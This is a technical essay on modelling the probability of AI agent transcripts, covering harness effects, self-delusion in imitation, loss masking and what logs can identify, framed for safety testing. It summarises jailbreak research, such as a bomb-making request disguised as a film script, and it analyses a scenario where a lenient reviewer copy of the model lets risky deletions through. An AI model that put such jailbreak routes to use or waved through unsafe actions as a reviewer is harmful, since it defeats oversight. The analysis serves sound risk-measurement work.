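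**Trimming** changes *g* and adds no factor to the product. In the folder example, suppose the harness discards each tool report before the model's next turn, so the model receives only the user's request. On each turn, the model deletes the folder with probability 0.01 and otherwise repeats the tool call. Over two turns, the risk of deletion is 1 − 0.99² = 0.020 in both environments, compared with 0.317 and 0.059 without trimming. But because the model now keeps calling the tool, the risk grows with the number of turns. With a limit of 40 turns, it is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰ = 0.33, whatever the tool reports.

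**Dropping earlier reasoning** also changes *g*. Z.ai's reasoning models, for example, have a setting that removes the reasoning from every turn but the last. The removed tokens still count towards the factor for the turn in which the model wrote them. If the log omits them too, we can't calculate that factor, because the probability of the visible answer is a sum over all the reasoning that could have led to it.

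A summary that the model writes is a model turn, even if the harness later presents it as a user's message. It contributes its own factor to the transcript's probability and becomes part of later prompts. Suppose the tool reports "in use", and the model's summary wrongly says "temporary" 5 per cent of the time. If the model responds to the summary as it would to the report, it deletes the folder with probability 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.049. A tester who supplies only correct summaries would measure 0.02 and miss more than half of the risk. If another model writes the summary, its probabilities belong to the environment kernel. A fixed summarizing rule, such as keeping the first line of each message, changes only *g*.

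**Malformed tool calls** mainly concern the environment kernel. Suppose the model leaves out a closing bracket. One harness may return an error as an ordinary environment message, while another adds the bracket and runs the tool. In both cases, the model's factor is the probability of the reply without the bracket. The repair is part of the environment kernel because it determines what the tool receives. It also affects *g* if the repaired call appears in the next prompt. The probability that the tool runs a particular command is the sum of the probabilities of all replies, well formed or not, that the harness turns into that command.

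Even a valid tool call can change when software stores it and writes it out again, as happened in all nine cases that Dong and Qin constructed. RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a training system for large models with several ways to check the messages that a harness sends back against the stored ones. The default compares everything that a chat template uses. The loosest setting ignores tool calls, so it treats two messages with the same visible text as identical even if they call different tools, and the training record can then show a call that the agent never made.

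### Same weights, different probabilities

Even when the tokens are exactly right, their probabilities depend on the program that computes them. Developers often sample replies with one program, built for speed, and train the model with another. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the differences in probability partly to rounding. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result.

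A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, and a tiny difference between the sampling and training programs can change which ones. Li and colleagues describe how a token could then have probability 0.9 in the sampling program and about 0.001 in the training program. RadixArk can record which sub-networks were used during sampling and use the same ones in training. For a sequence of 32,000 tokens in a model with 60 layers and eight sub-networks per token, the record takes about 60 megabytes.

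Li and colleagues also bound how far such differences can add up. They use the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the two programs' next-token distributions are never more than ε apart, their distributions over the first *n* tokens are at most *n*ε apart. For ε = 0.005 and 4,096 tokens, the bound is about 20, which is uninformative because the distance can't exceed 1.

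A better bound uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two programs' probabilities, taken over tokens that the sampling program draws. If this is at most δ at every history, the distance is at most √(*n*δ/2). With δ = 0.0001 and 4,096 tokens, that gives 0.45, so the bound allows an event with probability 0.1 in one program to have a probability of up to 0.55 in the other. If the environment kernel is the same for both programs, messages from tools don't loosen either bound, and *n* counts only the model's tokens.

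The main results of Li and colleagues bound a different quantity, the error in an estimate of how much training improves the model's average reward. The reward lies between 0 and 1. For 4,096 tokens and δ = 0.0001, the classical bound on the error is 1,677. Their own bounds reduce this to 8.2, or to 4.1 if the total variation distance is at most 0.005 per token and 0.05 for the whole reply. These values are assumed, not measured. Even 4.1 exceeds the largest possible reward, so none of these bounds is useful at this length. The 4.1 bound equals 4 × 4,096 × 0.005 × 0.05, so with the same distances it falls below 1 only for replies shorter than 1,000 tokens.

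All these training bounds depend on the largest difference at any history. A small average difference doesn't rule out a large one at a rare history. Li and colleagues therefore exclude a whole reply from training if the divergence at any of its tokens exceeds a threshold. When they trained Qwen3-8B-Base this way, the gap between the two programs stayed bounded. Safety testers have a similar problem, since close agreement on ordinary replies is little evidence about the unusual histories where a failure may occur.

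### What to fix and record

We have to say whether a transcript consists of tokens, text or stored messages before we can speak of its probability. Tokens are the simplest choice, because the probability of a text or a stored message is a sum over the token sequences that produce it.

We also have to fix everything that shapes the two kernels:

- the model's weights, the sampling settings, and the program and number format that compute the probabilities;
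- the tokeniser and the chat template;
- the harness's rules for building prompts, handling tool calls and ending runs;
- the environment, including the distribution of any hidden facts.

Even the weights may change during a run. In RadixArk's system, training can continue while agents work, so different turns may come from different versions of the model.

For every call to the model, the log should contain the exact prompt tokens, the sampled tokens and the probability the sampling program gave each sampled token. This includes calls the user never sees, such as calls that write summaries. Multiplying the recorded probabilities gives the model's share of the product.

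The recorded probabilities leave out the environment's contribution to the probability of the transcript. *T1* (2026), a study of agents that work in a computer terminal, stores the log-probabilities of sampled tokens and puts a zero at every masked position. Zero is the logarithm of 1, so if a tool's result is masked, summing the stored values treats that result as certain.

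## Can the model's own predictions of user and tool text stand in for the environment?

A language model can assign a probability to any token, including those written by users and tools. Its predictions can therefore fill in for the environment's factors, which the log of a run leaves out. Multiplying the model's probabilities for every token in the transcript gives the model's forecast of the transcript. In general, this is not the probability that the transcript occurs when the model runs with real users and tools.

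### The forecast and the joint measure

Let μ(*o*ₜ | *h*ₜ, *y*ₜ) be the probability that the model gives to the environment's message *o*ₜ. For a fixed opening text *x*, the forecast is

$$F(y_1, o_1, \ldots, y_T, o_T \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid h_t)\, \mu(o_t \mid h_t, y_t).$$

The joint measure uses the environment kernel ρ in place of μ. In the folder example, suppose the model assigns probability 0.8 to the tool reporting "temporary". The model's predicted probability of a deletion is then 0.01 + 0.99 × (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.02) = 0.489, whereas the true risk was 0.317 in one environment and 0.059 in the other.

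The probabilities of single transcripts can be much further apart. If μ gives each reply half the probability that ρ does, the forecast for a transcript with 20 replies is too low by a factor of about a million. Ortega and Braun point out that the average result a designer calculates from an agent's own predictions therefore generally differs from the average result in the real environment.

Training a model to predict users and tools better may not solve the problem, because a model can predict its training data perfectly and still give the wrong forecast for its own runs.

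### The prize-or-frog problem

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) show this in *Shaking the foundations* with an example of two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. Each arrangement is equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the box that contains it. The training data include the expert's choice and the contents of the opened box, but not what the expert knew.

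Half the records are therefore "box 1, prize" and half are "box 2, prize". A model that has learned these frequencies opens each box with probability 1/2, then predicts the prize with probability 1.

To derive that prediction, let θ be the number of the box with the prize and *a* the number of the opened box. If we treat the choice of box 1 as evidence, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\theta = 1 \mid a = 1) = \frac{1 \times \tfrac12}{1 \times \tfrac12 + 0 \times \tfrac12} = 1.$$

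The 1 and the 0 are the probabilities that the expert opens box 1 when the prize is in box 1 and in box 2. Averaging over θ then gives

$$P(\text{prize} \mid a = 1) = 1 \times 1 + 0 \times 0 = 1.$$

This is correct if the expert opened the box. But the model chose at random, so its choice is no evidence about θ.

Statisticians distinguish between observing a value (conditioning) and setting it (intervening). *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a lawn sprinkler. If the season affects when the sprinkler runs, then seeing it run is evidence about the season. Someone who turns it on by hand learns nothing about the season from seeing it run.

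The notation do(*a* = 1) means that someone sets *a* to 1. We then leave out the factor for the expert's choice, because θ no longer influences which box gets opened:

$$P(\theta = 1 \mid \mathrm{do}(a = 1)) = \frac{\tfrac12}{\tfrac12 + \tfrac12} = \tfrac12, \qquad P(\text{prize} \mid \mathrm{do}(a = 1)) = 1 \times \tfrac12 + 0 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac12.$$

The same calculation works for box 2. The table compares the probabilities of the four possible transcripts.

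| Transcript | Expert's records | Model's forecast | Model in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box 1, prize | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Box 1, frog | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Box 2, prize | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Box 2, frog | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

The forecast matches the expert's records exactly, but it assigns zero probability to half of what happens when the model plays. The cause is the same as in the private-note example. The expert's choice and the contents of the box both depend on θ, which the records leave out. The model's choice doesn't depend on θ, so the dependence between choice and contents in the training data disappears in deployment. Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion.

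We can't determine from the records alone which calculation is right. If a host always put the prize in whichever box the player had chosen, the records would look the same, but the model would also find the prize every time. We need to know whether the prize was in place before the player chose.

### Repeated choices

Ortega and colleagues also simulated a game with five slot machines. The best machine pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. An expert picks the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. A model imitates the expert for 20 rounds without knowing which machine is best. When it took its own past choices as evidence, it settled on a wrong machine in two of three runs. When it treated them as interventions, it was mostly choosing the best machine by the end of each run.

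Three runs are only an illustration, but we can calculate why the model gets stuck. Suppose it picks machine 3 and wins nothing. The expert is six times as likely to pick machine 3 if it is the best, so the choice multiplies the odds of machine 3 against any other machine by 6. The loss divides them by 3, so overall they double. Without the evidence from the choice, they would have fallen to a third of their earlier value.

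### The same error in text

In a text, the hidden fact can be anything the writer knew or intended but didn't write down. Ortega and colleagues consider a text in which a person supplies the first and third words and the model supplies the second. An ordinary language model uses all three words to infer the person's intention. The correct inference leaves out the probability of the second word, because the model chose it without knowing that intention. The second word still affects the inference through the third, which may be a response to it.

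*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author in the training text often know who it is, so the model may continue as if Maxwell were the author. When predicting the output of a search tool, it would then give too little probability to a different name.

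The folder example could go wrong in the same way. If a model learned from developers who deleted only folders they knew to be disposable, it would treat its own deletion of a folder as evidence that the folder was disposable. It would then predict too few complaints from users.

### When the forecast is right

The two calculations agree if no hidden fact influences both the actions in the training data and the replies to them, or if the history reveals any such fact. For example, if the history shows where the prize is before the model chooses, the choice adds no evidence about the location. Ortega and colleagues expect the error to be negligible in many practical settings because the observations contain enough information about the task.

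Whether the model's predictions are good enough depends on whether we care about the average run or the rare one. Suppose a label points to the box with the prize 99 per cent of the time. The expert still always finds the prize, so the model learns to open the labelled box with probability 0.99. It finds the prize with probability 0.99² + 0.01² = 0.980, and the forecast is 1, so the average error is small. But in one run out of 100, the model opens the other box, and a safety tester who wants to know what happens after that unusual action would get a forecast of 1 when the correct probability is 0.01.

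### Do trained models make this mistake?

Douglas and colleagues tested a small Transformer on a game in which a player flips switches to open a padlock. Ten of the 15 switches have the same correct setting in every game, and the correct settings of the other five change from game to game. The experts in the training data know the full code, so they always open the lock on the first attempt. The model therefore learns to predict that the lock will open once a player has flipped the last switches, even when the model itself is playing and has only guessed their settings.

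Douglas and colleagues measured the divergence between the model's predicted probability that the lock was open and the true probability. After they trained the model on its own games, with failures marked as failures, the divergence fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The model's success rate barely changed, from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent, so it had mainly become better at predicting its failures. They left full-scale language models to future work.

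Studies of larger models have found behaviour that resembles this error, but it may have other causes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) examines failed agent runs for signs that the model's earlier outputs had led it astray, for example by making it misjudge its progress. It estimates that this happened in roughly 20, 33 and 48 per cent of the failed runs on three benchmarks. These estimates come from reading the runs by hand, and the paper warns that judging whether a step was correct is partly subjective. A model that copies an earlier mistake could produce the same pattern without inferring anything about a hidden fact.

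In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), models were more reluctant to change an answer when they could see that they had given it. The effect disappeared when the researchers presented the answer as another model's. This is some evidence against simple self-delusion, in which a model would treat its own answer like anyone else's. The paper suggests that a drive for consistency explains the effect.

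To avoid the error, a model has to distinguish its own text from other people's. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the same text in an assistant, user or system message and compared the internal representations in 25 downloadable models. In 13 of them, the assistant version was distinct from the other two. Models with a stronger distinction also tended to have next-token predictions that differed more between versions. When asked, only seven of the 13 could reliably identify which messages were their own.

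When the researchers replaced the part of the representation that marked a message as the model's own, recognition disappeared in every model they edited. Much of the difference in next-token predictions also disappeared. Many chat models can therefore use authorship in their predictions, but the experiment doesn't show that they use it correctly. It also tests only the role label, since the text in the assistant message doesn't have to come from the model. A tool result that the harness pastes into an assistant message, as in the London weather example, could mislead a model that relies on the label.

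### Notation for the two products

Information theorists met a similar problem in communication with feedback, where a sender's next signal can depend on what the receiver has sent back. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) recounts James Massey's 1990 argument that a standard textbook formula could not describe this case. *Relating Granger causality to directed information theory for networks of stochastic processes* (2009) describes how Massey wrote the probability of the whole exchange as two products, one for each direction, and how Kramer later used the name "causal conditioning" for the rule that each message may depend only on what came before it.

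*Directed Information* (2026) marks causal conditioning with a double bar. Leaving the fixed opening text out of the notation, we can write

$$\pi(y_{1:T} \,\|\, o_{1:T-1}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid h_t), \qquad \rho(o_{1:T} \,\|\, y_{1:T}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \rho(o_t \mid h_t, y_t).$$

Here *y*₁:*T* stands for all the model's turns and *o*₁:*T* for all the replies. The joint measure is π(*y*₁:*T* ‖ *o*₁:*T*₋₁) ρ(*o*₁:*T* ‖ *y*₁:*T*), and replacing ρ with μ gives the forecast.

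A single bar would denote ordinary conditioning, which can give a different probability. Suppose the prize is in box 1 and the model picks one of two boxes at random. Given that the prize appears, the ordinary conditional probability that the model picked box 1 is 1. The causally conditioned probability is 1/2, because the model picked before anyone saw the prize.

The double bar separates the two sides, but it doesn't turn observed choices into interventions. If we calculate the environment's product from the expert's records, the probability of the prize is still 1, so we have to state which runs the probabilities come from.

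### Training and the model's predictions of other people's text

The training loss is a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct token. The proof in the appendix to Ortega and colleagues' paper shows that the loss for an action depends only on the model's probabilities for that action, and the loss for an observation depends only on its probabilities for that observation. If a developer applies the loss only to the model's own tokens (the actions), the loss does not push μ towards ρ. Ortega and colleagues suggest that this may be enough if the aim is only to learn a good policy.

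Two models could therefore treat folders identically and have the same training loss, while one gives "temporary" reports a probability of 80 per cent and the other 5 per cent. Their forecasts for a deletion would be 0.489 and 0.059. This training may also change μ, because the same weights produce both sets of probabilities, so a change that improves the model's own turns can also alter its predictions of user text.

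If the developer includes a loss on the environment's replies, the model's predictions depend on whose actions those replies follow. In the prize-or-frog problem, a model trained on replies to the expert's choices learns to predict the prize with probability 1. The correct probability is 1/2, which the model learns if it is trained on replies to its own random choices. Ortega and colleagues prove that training on replies to the model's own actions gives the correct predictions in general, provided the model is flexible enough to represent them.

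The model's own actions need a different training signal. At each step, an expert who knows the hidden fact says what they would have done, and the run then continues with the model's action. Recordings of experts can't replace this, because once the model acts differently from the expert, the recording no longer shows what happens next.

μ can approximate ρ when the model has learned from replies to its own messages. In that case, μ reflects the users and tools in those training runs, which may differ from later ones.

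### Conversational complexity

In *Conversational Complexity for Assessing Risk in Large Language Models*, Burden, Cebrian and Hernandez-Orallo (2024) use predictions of user text to measure how much effort it takes to get a harmful output. They first write the risk as a sum over users, conversations and outputs, weighted by harm. Since nobody can estimate all the probabilities in that sum, they propose looking only at the user's messages.

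Their conversational complexity is the length of the shortest program that could produce the user's messages, given the conversation so far. No algorithm can compute this exactly, so they estimate it with a reference model, LLaMA-2 7B:

$$\text{complexity} \approx -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 \mu_L(u_i \mid h_{i-1}).$$

Here *u*ᵢ is the user's *i*th message, *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the history before it, and μ_L is the reference model's probability. Ten bits correspond to a probability of about one in a thousand. In the notation above, the sum is the negative logarithm of the user's causally conditioned product, with the reference model's probabilities in place of those of real users.

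The score can pick out unexpected turns within a conversation. Burden and colleagues applied it to the journalist Kevin Roose's long exchange with Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. The score jumped when Roose introduced the idea of a "shadow self" and when he asked the chatbot to imagine destructive acts.

They then analysed about 40,000 conversations in which people had tried to provoke harmful replies from Anthropic's models. Harmful conversations tended to have higher scores than harmless ones, but the two groups' scores overlapped considerably. The score also correlated with the length of the user's messages at 0.949, so it added little to simply measuring that length.

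Burden and colleagues trained a classifier on complexity and length together. It ranked a harmful conversation above a harmless one 82 per cent of the time for the model without safety training and 62 per cent of the time for the model trained with human feedback. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

To convert complexity into risk, they weight the harm of each conversation by 2 to the power of minus its complexity. The simplest harmful conversation with the model that had no safety training contained a four-word request for sexual content. Its complexity was 43.7 bits, which gives a weight of about one in 14 trillion. This weight is the reference model's probability for one exact wording. Users can make the same request in many ways, so it can't be the chance that a user asks for such content.

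Real users also differ from the reference model. In one of the paper's examples, a user gets bomb-making instructions by disguising the request as a film script. LLaMA-2 gives this prompt a score of 352, which in bits corresponds to a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰⁶. If the prompt spread online and one user in a thousand pasted it into a chat, its real probability would be 0.001.

Burden and colleagues acknowledge that their weights may not match real users. They argue that their risk value still bounds the expected harm, up to a constant factor, for any computable distribution of user inputs. But the constant depends on the distribution and could be enormous. The guarantee also holds only for the exact complexity, not for the LLaMA-2 estimate of it.

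The formula also has no factor for the model's replies. If one model answers a simple request harmfully every time and another answers the same request harmfully once in a thousand attempts, the harmful conversation has the same weight for both. A trajectory risk would include the model's probability of giving the harmful answer.

Comparisons between conversations are easier to defend than the probabilities themselves. Burden and colleagues scored three routes to the bomb-making instructions with GPT-2, GPT-3 and LLaMA-2. All three reference models gave a plain two-step request a lower score than the film script or a short string of code. But their scores for that request ranged from 100 to 115 bits, a difference of a factor of about 33,000 in probability.

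## Which quantities belong to the model and which to the environment?

A risk figure calculated without the model's replies can be the same for a safe model and a dangerous one. We need to know whether a figure depends on the model kernel, the environment kernel or both before we can tell which conclusions it supports.

### Three groups

We call the model in the folder example A and add a second model, B. B deletes the folder at once with probability 0.05 and otherwise calls the tool. After a "temporary" report, B deletes the folder with probability 0.3, and after "in use" with probability 0.02, as A does. The table shows both models in both environments. The tool reports "temporary" 50 per cent of the time in one environment and 5 per cent in the other.

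| Probability that | A, 50% | A, 5% | B, 50% | B, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the model deletes after "temporary" | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| the tool reports "temporary" when called | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| a run reaches a "temporary" report | 0.495 | 0.0495 | 0.475 | 0.0475 |
| a run deletes the folder | 0.317 | 0.059 | 0.202 | 0.082 |

The top row depends only on the model, the second only on the environment, and the last two on both. Even which model is safer depends on the environment, since A has the higher risk in one environment and B in the other.

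**The model kernel** determines the distribution of the model's replies given the history so far. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate a quantity that depends on this distribution, the probability that a model's reply to one fixed request is harmful. That probability also depends on the classifier that decides what counts as harmful.

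The environment kernel determines how often a tool returns an error after a given call, but the error rate in a log also depends on which calls the model makes. Suppose a tool rejects every malformed call and fails on 1 per cent of the others. If 2 per cent of a model's calls are malformed, about 3 per cent of its calls return errors. If 20 per cent are malformed, about 21 per cent return errors, although the tool is the same.

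**The model and environment together** determine the trajectory risk, the share of transcripts that reach a given history, and any average over the histories that occur in a model's own runs. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, measured how evenly models that operate a computer terminal spread their probability over possible next tokens. One measurement averages over 200 of each model's own runs, so it depends on the histories that the model and terminal produced together. Another uses the same 200 recorded runs for every model, so differences in the result can come only from the models.

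### Settings and system prompts

Sampling settings could belong to either the model or the environment. We count them as part of the model kernel, so changing the settings changes the kernel. Someone else could define the model as the network alone and assign the sampling software to the environment. The joint measure would be the same, but "the model's probability of a harmful reply" would have no definite value until they also stated the settings.

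Angell and colleagues' results show how much this can matter. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests. When the software always took the most probable token, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6 per cent of the requests harmfully, and repeating the test this way should give the same replies. The researchers then drew 10,000 replies to each request at temperature 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unadjusted. Llama gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0 per cent of the requests, and Qwen to 63.9 per cent. These are shares of requests, so the probability of harm in any single reply may still be tiny.

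We also need a convention for whether system prompts belong to the model or the environment. *Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to train agents over many turns, treats system prompts, user queries and tool output as input to the model. In *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), a planner and several workers share one set of weights but have different system prompts, so it is more natural to put the prompt on the model's side and speak of a planner kernel and a worker kernel. The same applies to *Agentic Policy Optimization via Instruction-Policy Co-Evolution* (2025), where, as the title indicates, the instruction changes along with the model.

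Whether the system prompt belongs to the model or the environment affects what counts as a change of model. Suppose a company releases a new version of its model with a new system prompt. If the prompt belongs to the model, a tester compares two model kernels in one environment. If it is part of the opening text *x*, where the product formula puts it, the environment has changed too, and no transcript from the old version can occur with the new one.

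### Text in the assistant's role

Whether the model or the environment wrote a token is a matter of fact, so no convention is needed to decide it. For example, some programming interfaces let a user write the start of the assistant's message and have the model continue it. The user's words belong to the environment kernel even though they are labelled as the assistant's, and the model's factor covers only the tokens that the software samples afterwards.

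Suppose 10 per cent of users begin the assistant's message with "I will delete the folder now", and the model then deletes it with probability 0.9. These runs add 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 to the risk of deletion. If the model would write that opening itself with probability 0.001, a tester who assumed that the model wrote everything labelled "assistant" would calculate 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009, a hundred times too low.

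The harness can also write in the model's voice. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trains models to answer questions using a search engine. If a model's output contains neither a search query nor a final answer, the harness appends "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." to the model's text. The environment kernel gives this text probability 1, as it does the fixed weather report in the London example.

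### The cancellation identity

Suppose models A and B face the same environment and the same distribution of opening texts. Write τ for a transcript that is possible with B. The likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{P_A(\tau)}{P_B(\tau)} = \frac{\nu(x)\prod_t \pi_A(y_t \mid h_t)\,\rho(o_t \mid h_t, y_t)}{\nu(x)\prod_t \pi_B(y_t \mid h_t)\,\rho(o_t \mid h_t, y_t)} = \prod_t \frac{\pi_A(y_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_B(y_t \mid h_t)}.$$

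The environment's probabilities cancel in the ratio of a transcript's probabilities under the two models. For the transcript in which the agent calls the tool, reads "temporary" and deletes the folder, the ratio is (0.99 × 0.6)/(0.95 × 0.3) = 2.08 in both environments. Anyone who can run both models can compute it from their next-token probabilities, without knowing how often the tool reports "temporary".

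Now let one model face two environments, with kernels ρ₁ and ρ₂ and opening distributions ν₁ and ν₂. This time the model's factors cancel:

$$\frac{P_1(\tau)}{P_2(\tau)} = \frac{\nu_1(x)}{\nu_2(x)} \prod_t \frac{\rho_1(o_t \mid h_t, y_t)}{\rho_2(o_t \mid h_t, y_t)}.$$

For the same transcript, the ratio is 0.5/0.05 = 10 for either model. Both results follow from the way Armstrong and colleagues split a history's probability into an environment part and a policy part. The first ratio is much easier to use, because a language model provides a probability for every token, while users and most tools don't. But a developer needs the second ratio to carry a test result over to deployment, where the model stays the same and the environment changes.

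The identity holds if the environment is the same for both models at every history in the transcript, even if the environment is unpredictable. *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (2025) removes the environment's factor by assuming that software always responds to the same commands in the same way, which makes the factor 1. Comparing two models doesn't require this assumption, because a factor of 0.3 would also cancel.

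The paper adds that two policies trained in the same environment can produce the same set of transcripts. The environment rules out the same transcripts for both, but one model's sampling settings may also exclude replies that the other can give. If A can produce a transcript and B can't, the ratio has a zero denominator. Angell and colleagues use the ratio to estimate a model's rare harms using an altered model's replies, and they therefore require that the altered model can produce every reply that the model under test can.

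The cancellation applies to one transcript at a time. To compare risks, we add up the probabilities of many transcripts, and the environment affects how much each one contributes to the total. A's risk of deletion is 1.57 times B's in the 50 per cent environment and 0.71 times B's in the 5 per cent environment, even though the ratio of A's probability to B's for each transcript is the same in both.

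### Why training software masks tool output

Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights, written θ, to raise the average reward *J*. The policy gradient is the direction of change in θ that raises *J* fastest. If *R*(τ) is the reward for a transcript, then

$$\nabla J = \sum_\tau R(\tau)\, \nabla P_\theta(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau)\, \nabla \log P_\theta(\tau)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau) \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid h_t)\right].$$

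The second step uses the fact that ∇*P* equals *P* times ∇log *P*. The third step holds because the logarithm turns the product formula into a sum, and the terms for ν and ρ don't depend on the weights, so their gradients are zero. This is the same cancellation as between two models, in the case where the second differs only slightly from the first. *Who Deserves the Reward?* gives the same reason for optimising only the model's actions.

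A program can compute the gradient of *J* incorrectly by summing log-probabilities over the whole transcript. At a tool's tokens, the network supplies its own prediction μ of the tool's output, which depends on θ. The result then contains extra terms of the form *R*(τ) ∇log μ(*o*ₜ | *h*ₜ, *y*ₜ) that are not part of the gradient of *J*. Suppose the reward is 1 if the folder survives and 0 otherwise. In the 50 per cent environment, most of the runs in which A leaves the folder alone contain an "in use" report, so the extra terms tend to raise the probability the model assigns to that report, even though the tool's behaviour hasn't changed.

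Loss masking removes these terms by multiplying each token's contribution to the loss by 1 if the model wrote it and by 0 if it didn't. The tool's output stays in the history, so it still influences the model's later turns, as *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) points out.

Many training methods use the ratio of the updated model's probabilities to those of the version that generated the runs. *ReToolSQL* (2026), a study of agents that query databases, leaves tool tokens out of the loss and also out of this ratio, as the cancellation identity requires. It warns that unmasked training would reward a model for memorising the contents of particular databases. Jin and colleagues apply their mask to a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting version, where the environment's factors cancel for the same reason.

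Published formulas don't always show the mask. The training objective in Wang, Wang and colleagues' *RAGEN* (2025) averages over every token in a transcript, including the environment's. But Li, Zhou and colleagues, who based their code on RAGEN's, cite the paper as an example of masking. A mistake in the mask can go unnoticed because training still runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends building the mask as each piece of the transcript arrives, then checking that it has one entry per token, that each entry is 0 or 1, and that at least one token counts.

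Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with and without masking and tested them on seven sets of questions. With masking, the 7-billion-parameter model gave exactly the right answer to 43.1 per cent of questions on average, against 34.3 per cent without, and it did better on all seven sets. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 30.3 per cent with masking and 26.2 per cent without, but the unmasked version was slightly ahead on two of the sets. *ZeroSearch* (2025), which trains models with a simulated search engine, reports a smaller gap for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, 36.1 against 34.5 per cent. Training without masking therefore seems to lower accuracy in each case, but by quite different amounts.

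A model can still be trained to predict tool output as a separate goal. *ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) keeps tool output masked in the policy gradient and adds a second loss for predicting what the terminal returns. Unlike the mistaken extra terms, this loss does not depend on the reward, so the model learns as much about the terminal from a failed run as from a successful one.

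On a benchmark of 89 terminal tasks, the added loss raised the success rate of Qwen3-8B from 2.7 to 5.2 per cent and that of Qwen3-14B from 5.2 to 10.8 per cent. A third model, which had already been trained on expert runs, barely improved, from 7.6 to 7.9 per cent. When the added loss was given four times its chosen weight, training could collapse into runs whose terminal output was easy to predict and useless.

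Shrivastava and colleagues also tested how well the models predicted terminal output in another model's runs. Masked reinforcement learning alone hardly changed how well they did, which fits the earlier point that a loss on the model's own tokens doesn't move μ towards ρ.

Masking is also common when a model learns by imitating recorded runs, which the derivation doesn't cover. Zhang and colleagues trained models to imitate 50,000 recorded terminal runs with and without the mask, then gave both versions the same masked reinforcement learning. With 4 billion parameters, the version that imitated without the mask succeeded on 7.2 per cent of single attempts, against 5.6 per cent for the version that imitated with it. With 8 billion parameters, the unmasked version did worse on single attempts (11.0 against 12.3 per cent) but solved more tasks when given 16 attempts at each. Masked imitation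 also left the model worse at predicting the terminal's output than it was before the imitation training.

### What logs identify

A log contains only histories that the model and its environment produced together. Suppose a tester's folders are all in use and the tool always reports this. Model C behaves like model A, except that it always deletes the folder after a "temporary" report. In the tester's environment, A and C give every transcript the same probability, so the tester cannot distinguish them with any number of runs. In the 50 per cent environment, C deletes the folder with probability 0.01 + 0.99 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 0.515, compared with 0.317 for A.

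Two model kernels produce the same joint measure in an environment exactly when they agree at every history that can arise there just before a model turn. If they agree at all these histories, every factor in the product formula is the same. If they differ at one, some transcript that continues from it has a different probability.

Real logs are finite, so they can also miss histories that are possible but rare. Recording the probability of each sampled token makes the log more precise about the histories it contains, but does not add the missing ones.

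The environment's side has the same gap. If model A never calls the tool to list subfolders, A's logs don't contain the tool's response to that call, but a new model might make it in every run.

Testers can write a history containing a "temporary" report, feed it to the model and read off the probabilities, even if the environment would never produce that history. But there are far too many histories to try them all, and the results for one may not hold for similar ones. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. Testers can also send invented calls to a copy of a tool, but they have no copy of the users to test in the same way.

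### When the other agent is a copy of the model

So far, replacing the model has left the environment kernel unchanged, but this no longer holds when the environment contains copies of the model. Suppose an agent proposes to delete a folder with probability *p*, and a second copy of the model reviews the proposal and approves it with probability *q*. The probability of deletion is *pq*, which is 0.02 when *p* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.1.

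A new version of the model proposes deletion less often, with *p* = 0.1, but is a more lenient reviewer, with *q* = 0.4. If a tester tries the new agent with the old reviewer, the risk is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, half the old risk. If the company upgrades both copies, the risk is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, twice the old risk. The likelihood ratio between the versions must then also include the reviewer's messages, because their probabilities no longer cancel.

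Training is affected in the same way. The gradient of *pq* is *q*∇*p* + *p*∇*q*, and masking the reviewer's messages as though they came from a tool removes the second term. *MRC-MMAgent* (2026), which trains one model to play several roles, shows more generally that leaving out some of the model's own tokens gives the correct gradient, up to scaling, only if their contribution is uncorrelated with how well the run turns out. The mask therefore has to depend on which weights produced a message, regardless of the role they were playing. In the planner-and-worker system of *Who Deserves the Reward?*, the messages of both roles count towards the gradient, and only the tools' output is left out.

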